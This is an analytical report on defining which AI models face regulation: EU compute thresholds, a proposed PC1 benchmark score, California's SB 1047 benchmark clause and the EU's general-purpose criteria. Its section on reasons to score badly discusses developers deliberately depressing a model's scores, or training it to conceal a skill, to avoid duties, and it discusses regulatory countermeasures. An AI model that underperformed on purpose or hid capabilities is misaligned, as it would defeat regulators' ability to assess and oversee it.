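The Commission has the power to change the compute threshold and add benchmarks, but by late November 2026 there was no public sign that it had done either. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported in 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and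 EU governments had urged one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026, but Article 51 still contained the $10^{25}$ figure in September. The scientific panel was still working out the scope of its work on evaluations in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, but it is becoming less selective as more models cross it. The trade blog Tech Jacks Solutions reported in 2026, citing Epoch AI data, that more than 30 models had done so. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expects hundreds within a few years, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

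### How the proposed test works

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose the PC1 test in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which had assembled 15 outside experts to advise on the Act. The editors state that the report gives its authors' opinion and isn't the Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

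They begin with criteria for choosing benchmarks:

- Researchers and developers should generally accept the benchmark. More than 100 citations would be one sign of this.
- It should measure general capabilities or add skills that the other benchmarks don't test.
- It must not be saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.
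- Its questions should be public if developers are to run the test themselves.
- It shouldn't cost much more than $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days to set up and run.

Public questions make contamination more likely, so the proposal also suggests the regulator could keep hidden test sets. If a benchmark is too expensive, the regulator could use a sample of its questions.

The proposed set has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four. GPQA-diamond has difficult science questions, MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a mathematics test, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench have longer software and machine-learning tasks, and the proposal includes only part of each to save money. The worked example covers only the first four benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well a model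 carries out long tasks with tools.

The calculation starts from a table of models and their scores. For each benchmark $i$, one subtracts the average score $m_i$ from the model's score $x_i$, divides by the benchmark's spread $s_i$, and multiplies by $p_i$, the weight that PC1 gives the benchmark:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

Once the regulator has fixed the averages, spreads and weights, the formula reduces to a weighted sum and a constant. With scores written as fractions from 0 to 1, the example gives:

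$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA-diamond} + 2.30\,\text{MATH-level-5} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

A score of zero is the average for the models in the table. An extra percentage point on GPQA-diamond raises the score by 0.033, compared with 0.020 for HumanEval, mainly because the models' GPQA-diamond scores were less spread out. After allowing for spread, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, with shares of 0.264, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.233.

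The threshold is the score of a reference model, which the regulator would choose on legal, policy and risk grounds. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, but only as an illustration. They note that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

The choice of reference model matters a great deal, since nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o but only two score at least as high as o1-preview, an early version of o1. PCA doesn't settle this choice, because it ranks the models without showing where the "most advanced" group ends. Under the proposal, the threshold goes between the weakest model in that group and the strongest model outside it, so someone must first decide which models belong.

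### Results for 33 models

The table shows 12 of the 33 models, with benchmark scores in percent.

| Rank | Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | PC1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.11 |
| 2 | o1-preview | 81.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 2.79 |
| 5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 1.83 |
| 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 93.9 | 1.78 |
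| 8 | Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 1.11 |
| 9 | GPT-4o (threshold) | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |
| 10 | Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.52 |
| 28 | Llama 2 7B | 8.3 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 15.2 | −1.75 |
| 31 | DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.66 |
| 32 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 80.5 | −3.48 |
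| 33 | Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.96 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept with many known failures. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept reaching its response length limit before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that doesn't reason at length, came fifth.

Other rows look wrong too. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, appears to beat o1-preview on hard mathematics. QwQ-32B-Preview scores 2.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10 percent. The researchers also filled in a few missing scores with a statistical estimate, which may be why the two Llama 2 models have identical results on GPQA-diamond.

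These errors also affect the formula, since its averages, spreads and weights come from the same table. PC1 explains 69 percent of the variance, the second component 18 percent and the third 6 percent. Ruan and colleagues, whose method the proposal follows, found nearly 80 percent for PC1. The odd rows may have lowered PC1's share, because no ordinary model has a profile like Llama 2 7B's. Anyone building a real test would need to correct these results before computing weights.

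The proposal tests how stable the ranking is by adding random noise to every score and comparing the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, so about nine of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order. A standard deviation of 5 points gave 0.91. For 10 points, the report gives both 0.72 and 0.82.

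Removing any one benchmark left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two left it between 0.80 and 0.88. The ranking also stayed fairly stable when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed models from the table. Tau was 0.98 with 20 models removed and 0.81 with 30 removed.

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. The results support this for the ranking as a whole, but a legal test depends on whether each model is above or below the threshold. In the formula, noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark changes a model's score by about 0.13. Mistral Large scores only 0.05 below GPT-4o, so if the threshold were held fixed, this noise would lift it above the threshold about a third of the time. None of the robustness tests measures how often noise moves a model across the threshold.

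The robustness tests also provide little evidence about specialised models, because most models in the table do well or badly on all four benchmarks. A specialised model's rank would depend much more on the weights and on which benchmarks are included.

### Two specialised models

Two invented models show how the formula treats specialists. The first is outstanding at mathematics and programming, and the second at science questions.

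| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | PC1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming specialist | 45 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 1.02 |
| Science specialist | 60 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |

The science specialist's score is

$$2.60(0.60) + 3.27(0.90) + 2.30(0.30) + 1.98(0.60) - 5.25 = 1.13$$

Both specialists score above the threshold, although each does much worse than GPT-4o on at least two of the four tests. This is possible because, in a weighted sum, high scores on some tests can offset low scores on others.

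Their status also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Without GPQA-diamond, the science specialist would be behind GPT-4o on every remaining test, so no positive weights could put it ahead. The proposal includes a simplified version that replaces the PCA weights with roughly equal ones, which Hobbhahn and colleagues say may lose very little accuracy. A plain average of the percentages puts the same nine of the 33 real models at or above GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o averages 63.8, the mathematics specialist 67.5 and the science specialist 60, so the simplification would change the result for the science specialist.

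The proposal has another feature that excludes both specialists. To avoid running expensive tests on weak models, it works in steps:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65 percent is out.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A model needs at least 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5 to continue.
3. The developer runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

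These percentages are illustrative. If they were applied to the models in the table, MMLU-Pro would rule out 19 and the next two tests would rule out another three, so only 11 would take the full set. Those 11 would include all nine models at or above the threshold.

Both specialists would fail at MMLU-Pro, where they score 45 and 60 percent. Each would also miss one of the later minimums, the mathematics specialist on GPQA-diamond and the science specialist on MATH-level-5. The steps save money, but they also turn part of the test into a conjunctive rule, under which a model must meet every minimum. A model with 64 percent on MMLU-Pro and full marks on the other three benchmarks would fail, even though its PC1 score of 3.96 would be higher than that of any model in the table.

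This may be the right result for the mathematics specialist, because the law is about the most advanced general-purpose models, and a model that scores 45 percent on a broad test of knowledge is hardly one of them.

The science specialist is more worrying. Suppose its knowledge of biology and chemistry would help someone build a weapon. Its developer would stop after the 60 percent on MMLU-Pro, so the regulator would never see the 90 percent on GPQA-diamond. The developer would also avoid the duties to evaluate the model and assess its risks, which are the most likely way for anyone to discover the danger. A high score on science questions is a good reason to look for a dangerous capability, though it doesn't prove there is one. A separate rule could require further tests for any model with an outstanding science score, whatever its overall score.

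The compute presumption might not apply to such a specialist model either, since it could be small. The Commission could still classify it by its own decision, but would have to learn about the model some other way and show that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

None of the apparently valid results in the table is nearly as uneven as the science specialist's. MMLU-Pro also includes science questions, so a model that excelled at science would gain some marks there too. Whether a developer could build such a model on purpose depends on how separate the underlying abilities are, which remains unsettled.

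Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise that the result is only as general as the benchmarks used to produce it. For example, they say coding tests would be useless for assessing biological capabilities. A regulator worried about those capabilities would therefore need a separate biology score.

### Reasons to score badly

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a legal threshold gives them a reason to want low ones, because they have fewer duties for a model that falls below it. Developers already have this incentive when they use benchmark results to contest the compute presumption.

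Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways a developer could lower a model's score. The developer could train the model to do worse, either on everything or only on the benchmark where a worse result lowers the total most. The developer could also leave the model unchanged and use poor elicitation.

The minimum scores make cheating easier. Under the formula alone, o3-mini's GPQA-diamond score would have to fall from 66.2 to below 2 percent to bring the model under the threshold, and nobody would believe that result. With the minimums, its MMLU-Pro score would only have to fall from 79.2 to just under 65 percent, which is ordinary for a smaller model.

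The proposal would bar developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and statistical checks or whistleblowers might expose those that did. The regulator would specify how to run each test. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, the model would reason before answering, with no worked examples in the prompt. The MMLU-Pro score would come from one run, and each of the other scores would be the average of three. If the regulator got a much better result than the developer with the same methods, the regulator's result would count.

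These detailed instructions would make poor testing less likely, but the published settings don't specify a maximum response length. A limit on response length ruined DeepSeek-R1's result, and a developer could use one to ruin a result deliberately. For tests with software tools, the proposal calls for only a basic set, because the goal is to compare models rather than to get the best performance from each one. That is reasonable for a ranking if the tools suit every model about equally well, but less suitable for judging danger.

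Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This should work best for benchmarks that customers still care about. A developer might lose few sales over a low score on an old test if it could advertise excellent results on newer ones, but those results would give the regulator a reason to check the low score.

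The regulator's ability to test models itself is the strongest of these safeguards, and the EU has already provided for it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. If the information it receives is insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. This would help to catch careless or deliberately poor testing, though it wouldn't reveal a skill the developer had trained the model to conceal.

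### Updates every six months

The proposal recommends that the regulator review the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months. The worked example shows why reviews would be necessary. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro was close to it. They considered GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 still useful in February 2025.

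By late 2026, GPQA-diamond was saturated in the usual sense, with a top score of about 95 percent. The leading models score between the high 80s and 90 percent on MMLU-Pro, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so that benchmark also separates them poorly. HumanEval and MATH-level-5 are very probably saturated as well, since o3-mini had reached 97.0 and 95.2 percent on them by early 2025.

The proposal itself defines saturation much more strictly, as a top score within one percentage point of the maximum. GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro, with top scores of about 95 and 90 percent, would therefore both stay in the set. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator set a lower maximum to allow for faulty questions, but someone would first have to estimate how many there are.

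Old benchmarks would leave little room for a new threshold. A model with 90 percent on MMLU-Pro and 95 percent on each of the other three would score 4.26, and the maximum is only 4.90. If the threshold were 4.26, a model with full marks on three benchmarks would need about 80 percent on GPQA-diamond. The formula would then work almost like a conjunctive rule, which requires a high score on every benchmark, and neither specialist would come near the threshold even without the minimum scores.

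Updating the table of models could also give small score differences too much weight, because the formula divides by each benchmark's spread. In the example, HumanEval scores have a spread of roughly 24 points. If the new table contained only leading models, with a spread of 2 points, each point on HumanEval would count about 12 times as much, even if the differences were mostly noise. Under the proposal, the regulator would reduce this risk by keeping a wide range of models in the table, but that means running each new benchmark on older and weaker models too.

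Some older models could also lose their classification without changing, because the threshold would rise as better models appeared. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect this, and it follows from a legal definition that compares each model with the most advanced ones. The rising threshold would keep the group of classified models small, which the fixed compute threshold doesn't do. But an older model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a stronger one comes out, so a relative threshold is a poor way to decide when to stop watching for a particular danger.

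### How the test compares with the compute rule

The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is far above the threshold. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP from the Austrian regulator RTR.

DeepSeek-V3 appears to be well below it. DeepSeek has reported that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, a short piece of text, and that it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token:

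$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Above the compute threshold of $10^{25}$? | Yes | No |
| PC1 score | 0.52 | 1.83 |
| Above the example's score threshold of 0.99? | No | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama on all four benchmarks with less than a tenth of Llama's estimated compute. Any set of positive weights would therefore put DeepSeek-V3 ahead, so no score threshold could cover Llama without also covering DeepSeek-V3. Llama's 35.9 percent on GPQA-diamond would also be too low for the second step of the proposed test.

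This example favours benchmarks, since the law is about capabilities and compute is only a proxy for them. The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Still, one pair of models can't show how often the compute rule ranks models in the wrong order, and leaked benchmark questions could have raised either model's scores.

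Compute also has the practical advantage of allowing early notice. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of reasonably foreseeing that they will, which, as Orrick points out, can be before training is complete. A benchmark test can't give notice that early because it needs a model that can already answer the questions.

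## The benchmark clause in California's SB 1047

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 initially used benchmark scores to help define which AI models were powerful enough to regulate. The bill would have required developers of these models to secure them against theft, keep the ability to shut them down, and take precautions against mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. For its first four months, it covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Wiener then removed the benchmark clause, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

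### Twelve versions of the bill

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, starting with the one Wiener introduced on 7 February. That first version covered any model that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance" on commonly used benchmarks, and it left the details to industry best practices and standard-setting organisations. A separate line covered any model that fell short on one benchmark but otherwise had similar general capability.

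In this version, the words "in 2024" followed the compute threshold, so a literal reader could have thought the threshold applied only to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that the words were left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

By 16 April, the phrase "in 2024" had moved to the benchmark clause of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The clause now covered a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024. The comparison would rely on benchmarks commonly used to measure the "general performance" of leading models, where the February version had said only "performance". The new clause no longer mentioned standard-setting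 organisations or models that fell short on one benchmark.

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with the clause still in it. The 5 June version removed the clause and added a minimum training cost.

| Version | Compute | Benchmarks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Or similar performance | No test |
| 16 April | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Or general performance similar to or better than that of a $10^{26}$ FLOP model from 2024 | No test |
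| 5 June | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | No test | And above $100 million |
| 3 September (final) | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP; a state agency could change the figure from 2027 | No test | And above $100 million |

The final text also covered models made by training a covered model further, if that training used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

### What the clause was for

The clause was meant to cover models that were trained with less compute than the threshold but were as capable as the models above it. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability because training methods and data improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, though their estimate was very uncertain. At that rate, matching a $10^{26}$ FLOP model from 2024 would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025, $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026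 and $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ in 2027. A law with only a compute threshold would cover none of these later models, even though they would be as capable as the 2024 model.

The April wording fixed the standard at the level of 2024, so the bill would have covered more models every year. The EU's standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the leading models, so an older model can stop meeting it while still dangerous. A fixed standard avoids this, but it eventually covers models that are cheap, common and far behind the leaders.

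### The objections

Many critics objected to this growing scope. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a worry that the bill would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability. The policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that a performance test would apply to startups and large companies alike, regardless of their compute spending. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the clause anti-competitive because a company that matched the leaders with a smaller model would still face the same compliance costs.

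These critics were right about the direction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated that $10^{26}$ FLOP cost about $70 million. At that price, the equivalent model of 2027 in the calculation above would need only about $320,000 of compute. Supporters of the bill replied that its purpose was to make highly capable models safe, and that $10^{26}$ FLOP was only the best available way to guess which models those would be. If a model that costs $320,000 is as dangerous as one that costs $70 million, there is no safety reason to exempt it, but its developer would find the duties much harder to afford.

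The clause was also vague. A critic quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) complained that "undefined benchmarks" would decide which models the bill covered. The clause had been removed more than two months before the article appeared in August, but the description was accurate for the April text, which didn't list any benchmarks, say how close a score had to be to count as similar, or give a rule for combining the scores. Formulas that might have filled the gap, such as the ECI and Hobbhahn and colleagues' PC1 test, weren't published until 2025.

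Timing made this worse, because the bill's duties began before training, when a model has no scores and a developer would have had to predict them. An established developer could have extrapolated from its own earlier models, since capability rises fairly steadily with compute within a family of models. A newcomer with an unusual design would have had much less evidence to base a prediction on. The wording also left unclear what would happen if a model turned out much better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

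The developer would also have been comparing its model with one that might not exist. Orrick (2024) noted in July that no publicly disclosed model had passed the compute threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's office said models above it would be substantially more powerful than any existing system. Even once such models existed, their scores could differ widely, because a badly trained $10^{26}$ FLOP model might score no better than a good model with a tenth of the compute. Supporters read the clause as referring to what a competent developer could achieve with $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024, so one bad model wouldn't lower the standard. Some suggested adding this interpretation to the text.

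Some supporters of the bill also preferred a plain compute threshold. They argued that developers can raise benchmark scores without improving a model's general capability, and that disputes over which models the bill covered would be hard to settle. A compute threshold would also guarantee that every covered model had been expensive to train, which would reassure small developers.

### A mathematics specialist under three readings

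Another objection was that the clause might cover a model because it did well on a single test. Whether it could have depends on how one reads the clause. In a made-up example, a model trained mainly to solve mathematics problems takes four tests, and "similar" means no more than 5 points below the reference model, a typical $10^{26}$ FLOP model from 2024.

| Test | Reference model | Mathematics specialist |
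|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 98 |
| Programming | 70 | 60 |
| Science | 60 | 50 |
| General knowledge | 80 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 62 |

If a similar score on any one benchmark is enough, the bill covers the specialist because of its mathematics score. The bill's scope would then also depend on how many benchmarks are in common use, since a narrow model could qualify by scoring well on any new one.

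If coverage depends on the average score, the specialist needs 65 and gets 62, so the bill doesn't cover it. But the list could include two mathematics tests, since developers in 2024 commonly reported both GSM8K and the harder MATH. If both models score the same on the second test as on the first, the specialist's average rises to 69.2 while the reference model's stays at 70, and the bill covers the specialist. The bill would also cover it with the original four tests if the allowed gap were 10 points instead of 5.

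If the model must be similar on every benchmark, the specialist is clearly not covered, because it scored 40 in general knowledge. This reading protects specialists best, but it also makes the law easy to avoid. A model that scored 95 in mathematics, programming and general knowledge would be exempt if it scored 54 in science, one point too low to count as similar. The February version had closed this gap with its line about models that fell short on one benchmark, but the April version had no such line.

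Supporters answered the objection by pointing to the word "general". They said the clause called for an overall judgement of a model's performance, and that being good at one thing doesn't make a model dangerous in general. The rest of the April text fits this view. The drafters wrote "all benchmarks" in another provision, where they wanted a condition to hold on every test, but they used neither "any" nor "all" in the benchmark clause. An average or something like it is therefore the most natural reading, and the bill probably wouldn't have covered a model that was strong only in mathematics.

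However, the missing details matter most if the clause is read as referring to an average. Adding one test changed the specialist's status, and widening the margin changed it again, but the bill gave no guidance on which tests to use or how wide the margin should be. The worry about specialists was therefore exaggerated, given the bill's text, but it was a good example of why the bill needed a list of benchmarks and a formula.

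### The exemption for models without hazardous capabilities

Supporters also argued that a covered model didn't necessarily face heavy duties. The April version included a "limited duty exemption" for models without hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. To qualify, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had such a capability or came close to having one.

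A developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing the planned model with an existing one. The new model had to be weaker on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to either have the exemption already or be one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". A developer that couldn't make this claim had to put safeguards in place during training. It could then test the finished model and claim the exemption if it found no hazardous capabilities.

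The benchmark clause would have addressed much of the concern about cheap models. Once one leading developer had shown that a powerful model was safe enough to be exempt, anyone planning a weaker one could have relied on that result. Only developers at the frontier would have needed to run the full set of tests. A developer that claimed the exemption in error but in good faith could have stayed within the law by reporting the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until it complied.

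The quick route was still narrow, because the new model had to score lower on every benchmark. Suppose there are ten benchmarks, and a slightly weaker model has a 90 percent chance of scoring lower on each, independently of the others. Its chance of scoring lower on all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. A developer would have had to certify such a prediction under penalty of perjury.

The exemption was stricter on specialist models than the benchmark clause was. If the mathematics specialist had been trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, the compute threshold would have covered it regardless of its scores. Its 98 in mathematics would have ruled out the quick route unless an exempt model scored even higher. It would have needed safeguards during training and tests afterwards, even if it could do nothing dangerous.

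That strictness makes more sense for a model with outstanding biology scores. An average could hide its strength in biology, but a single high score would have blocked the quick exemption. This protection depended on the benchmarks including a biology test, but the bill referred only to benchmarks of general performance. The protection also applied only to models the bill already covered, so a small biology model would probably never have been considered for the exemption.

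Benchmark scores could also have made a new model look less capable than it was. If training on the test questions had inflated an exempt model's scores, an equally capable new model without that training might have scored lower on every test. The second condition, on general capability, would have given the state grounds to object, but the bill didn't say how to measure general capability apart from those benchmarks.

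### What the cost threshold changed

The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the June amendment "The Big Flip". He argued that the earlier bill would have grown stronger over time, whereas the new version would grow weaker. The benchmark clause had been an alternative to the compute threshold, but the cost threshold was an extra condition that a model had to meet as well. As compute becomes cheaper, a developer can buy more than $10^{26}$ FLOP for $100 million, so the effective compute threshold becomes

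$$10^{26} \times \max\left(1,\ \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{\text{price of } 10^{26}\text{ FLOP}}\right)$$

If training with $10^{26}$ FLOP cost $70 million, as Clark estimated, the bill would have covered only models trained with more than about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the price of compute then halved, that threshold would have risen to $2.9 \times 10^{26}$. The strongest uncovered model would have improved both because developers could buy more compute for the same money and because they could get more capability from the same compute. The bill's $100 million cost threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026.

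Zvi hoped this would make little practical difference. He expected the largest developers to spend far more than $100 million on their biggest models, so a model just below the threshold would usually be less capable than a covered one. Such a model could have claimed the exemption anyway, so leaving it out of the bill would spare its developer little more than paperwork.

The exemption disappeared soon afterwards. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing it and letting a state body update the compute threshold from 2027. The committee presented the $100 million minimum as a protection for small developers, since only the legislature could change it.

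The California Legislature's final text kept this arrangement, which left the state little power to respond to more efficient training. The agency could remove models from the law by raising the compute threshold, but it couldn't bring in a cheap model by lowering it. If the agency had lowered the threshold to $10^{25}$ FLOP because models of that size had become dangerous, such a model would still have been exempt because, at Clark's price, it would cost about $7 million to train.

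Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The benchmark clause would have addressed his concern about size, since it could cover a small model with strong general performance. It would have done little about specialised models, because a model that is dangerous in one field can have poor general scores.

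### The laws that followed

California's next law on advanced AI, SB 53, has no benchmark test. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and other major changes. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on mathematics would therefore fall outside SB 53 at any amount of compute, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it above the threshold. The strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

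New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two thresholds as SB 1047's final text, $10^{26}$ FLOP and $100 million. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The threshold for a distilled model was a compute cost of only $5 million, provided that the stronger model was itself covered. This was another way to reach cheap but capable models, without comparing scores, but it missed models that were cheap because their developers had found better training methods of their own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

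Leaving out benchmarks makes these laws much easier to apply, but it also means they don't cover a model trained with little compute, however capable it is. This may not matter much for models that only match the best of 2024, since the public has used models of roughly that standard for some time. It matters more for a model that matches today's best models with a fraction of their compute. SB 1047's original clause would have covered such a model, because it would easily exceed the 2024 standard. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

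## How the EU separates specialised models from general-purpose ones

The duties that follow from Article 51 of the EU AI Act apply only to general-purpose models. A specialised model can't be classified as having systemic risk, however much compute its developer used and however well it scores in its own field. The Commission can classify a model by its own decision, but only if the model is general-purpose. Regulators therefore have to decide whether a model is general before they compare it with the most advanced ones.

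Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties of developers of general-purpose models: keeping technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, having a copyright policy, and publishing a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026, including the power to restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

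### The Commission's criterion

The legal definition contains no numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply some, because the Commission wanted conditions that small developers could check easily. A model should normally count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.
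- It can generate language (text, computer code or speech), or generate images or video from text.

The compute figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. A billion-parameter model reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The Commission first proposed $10^{22}$, as Orrick notes. It raised the figure because its examples of models below $10^{23}$ were research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative.

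The second condition favours language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission considers image and video generators narrower, but still flexible enough to qualify.

A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, and a model that has significant generality is general-purpose even if it does not meet them. The guidelines' examples of the first case are specialised models, each trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

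| What the model does | Meets the two conditions? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes |
| Reads text aloud | Yes |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes |
| Generates music from text prompts that include lyrics | Yes |
| Generates sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | Yes |
| Plays chess or video games | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No |

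The Commission would leave out all eight models if they can do only these tasks competently. Six of them meet both conditions, so they are kept out only by the exception, which depends on a judgement about how narrow a model is. That judgement is easy for a model that only transcribes speech but much harder for one that does twenty different jobs in chemistry. The guidelines don't explain how different two tasks must be to count as distinct.

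In a Q&A published before the guidelines, the European Commission noted that a model can still count as general-purpose after its developer has made it particularly good at one task. A chatbot with extra training in law, for example, usually keeps its other abilities. Another company that does this extra training takes on the duties of a developer of a general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

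The criterion appears not to have changed in 2026. In July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the figure as $10^{23}$ FLOP, although it dated the guidelines to 2026 instead of 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means. The Commission has said it may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

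### A test of four abilities

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure generality directly. They wrote the paper for the Joint Research Centre, in the same series as Hobbhahn and colleagues' PC1 proposal, and neither represents the Commission's position.

Their procedure first excludes any model that can't take instructions for different tasks. The instructions can be text, speech or a few worked examples. The remaining models take tests of four abilities:

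- Attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information.
- Comprehension and expression.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning.

Burden and colleagues chose these from a list of 14 abilities inspired partly by CHC theory. They left out several, including vision, hearing, planning and social understanding, and acknowledge that a different selection could be defensible.

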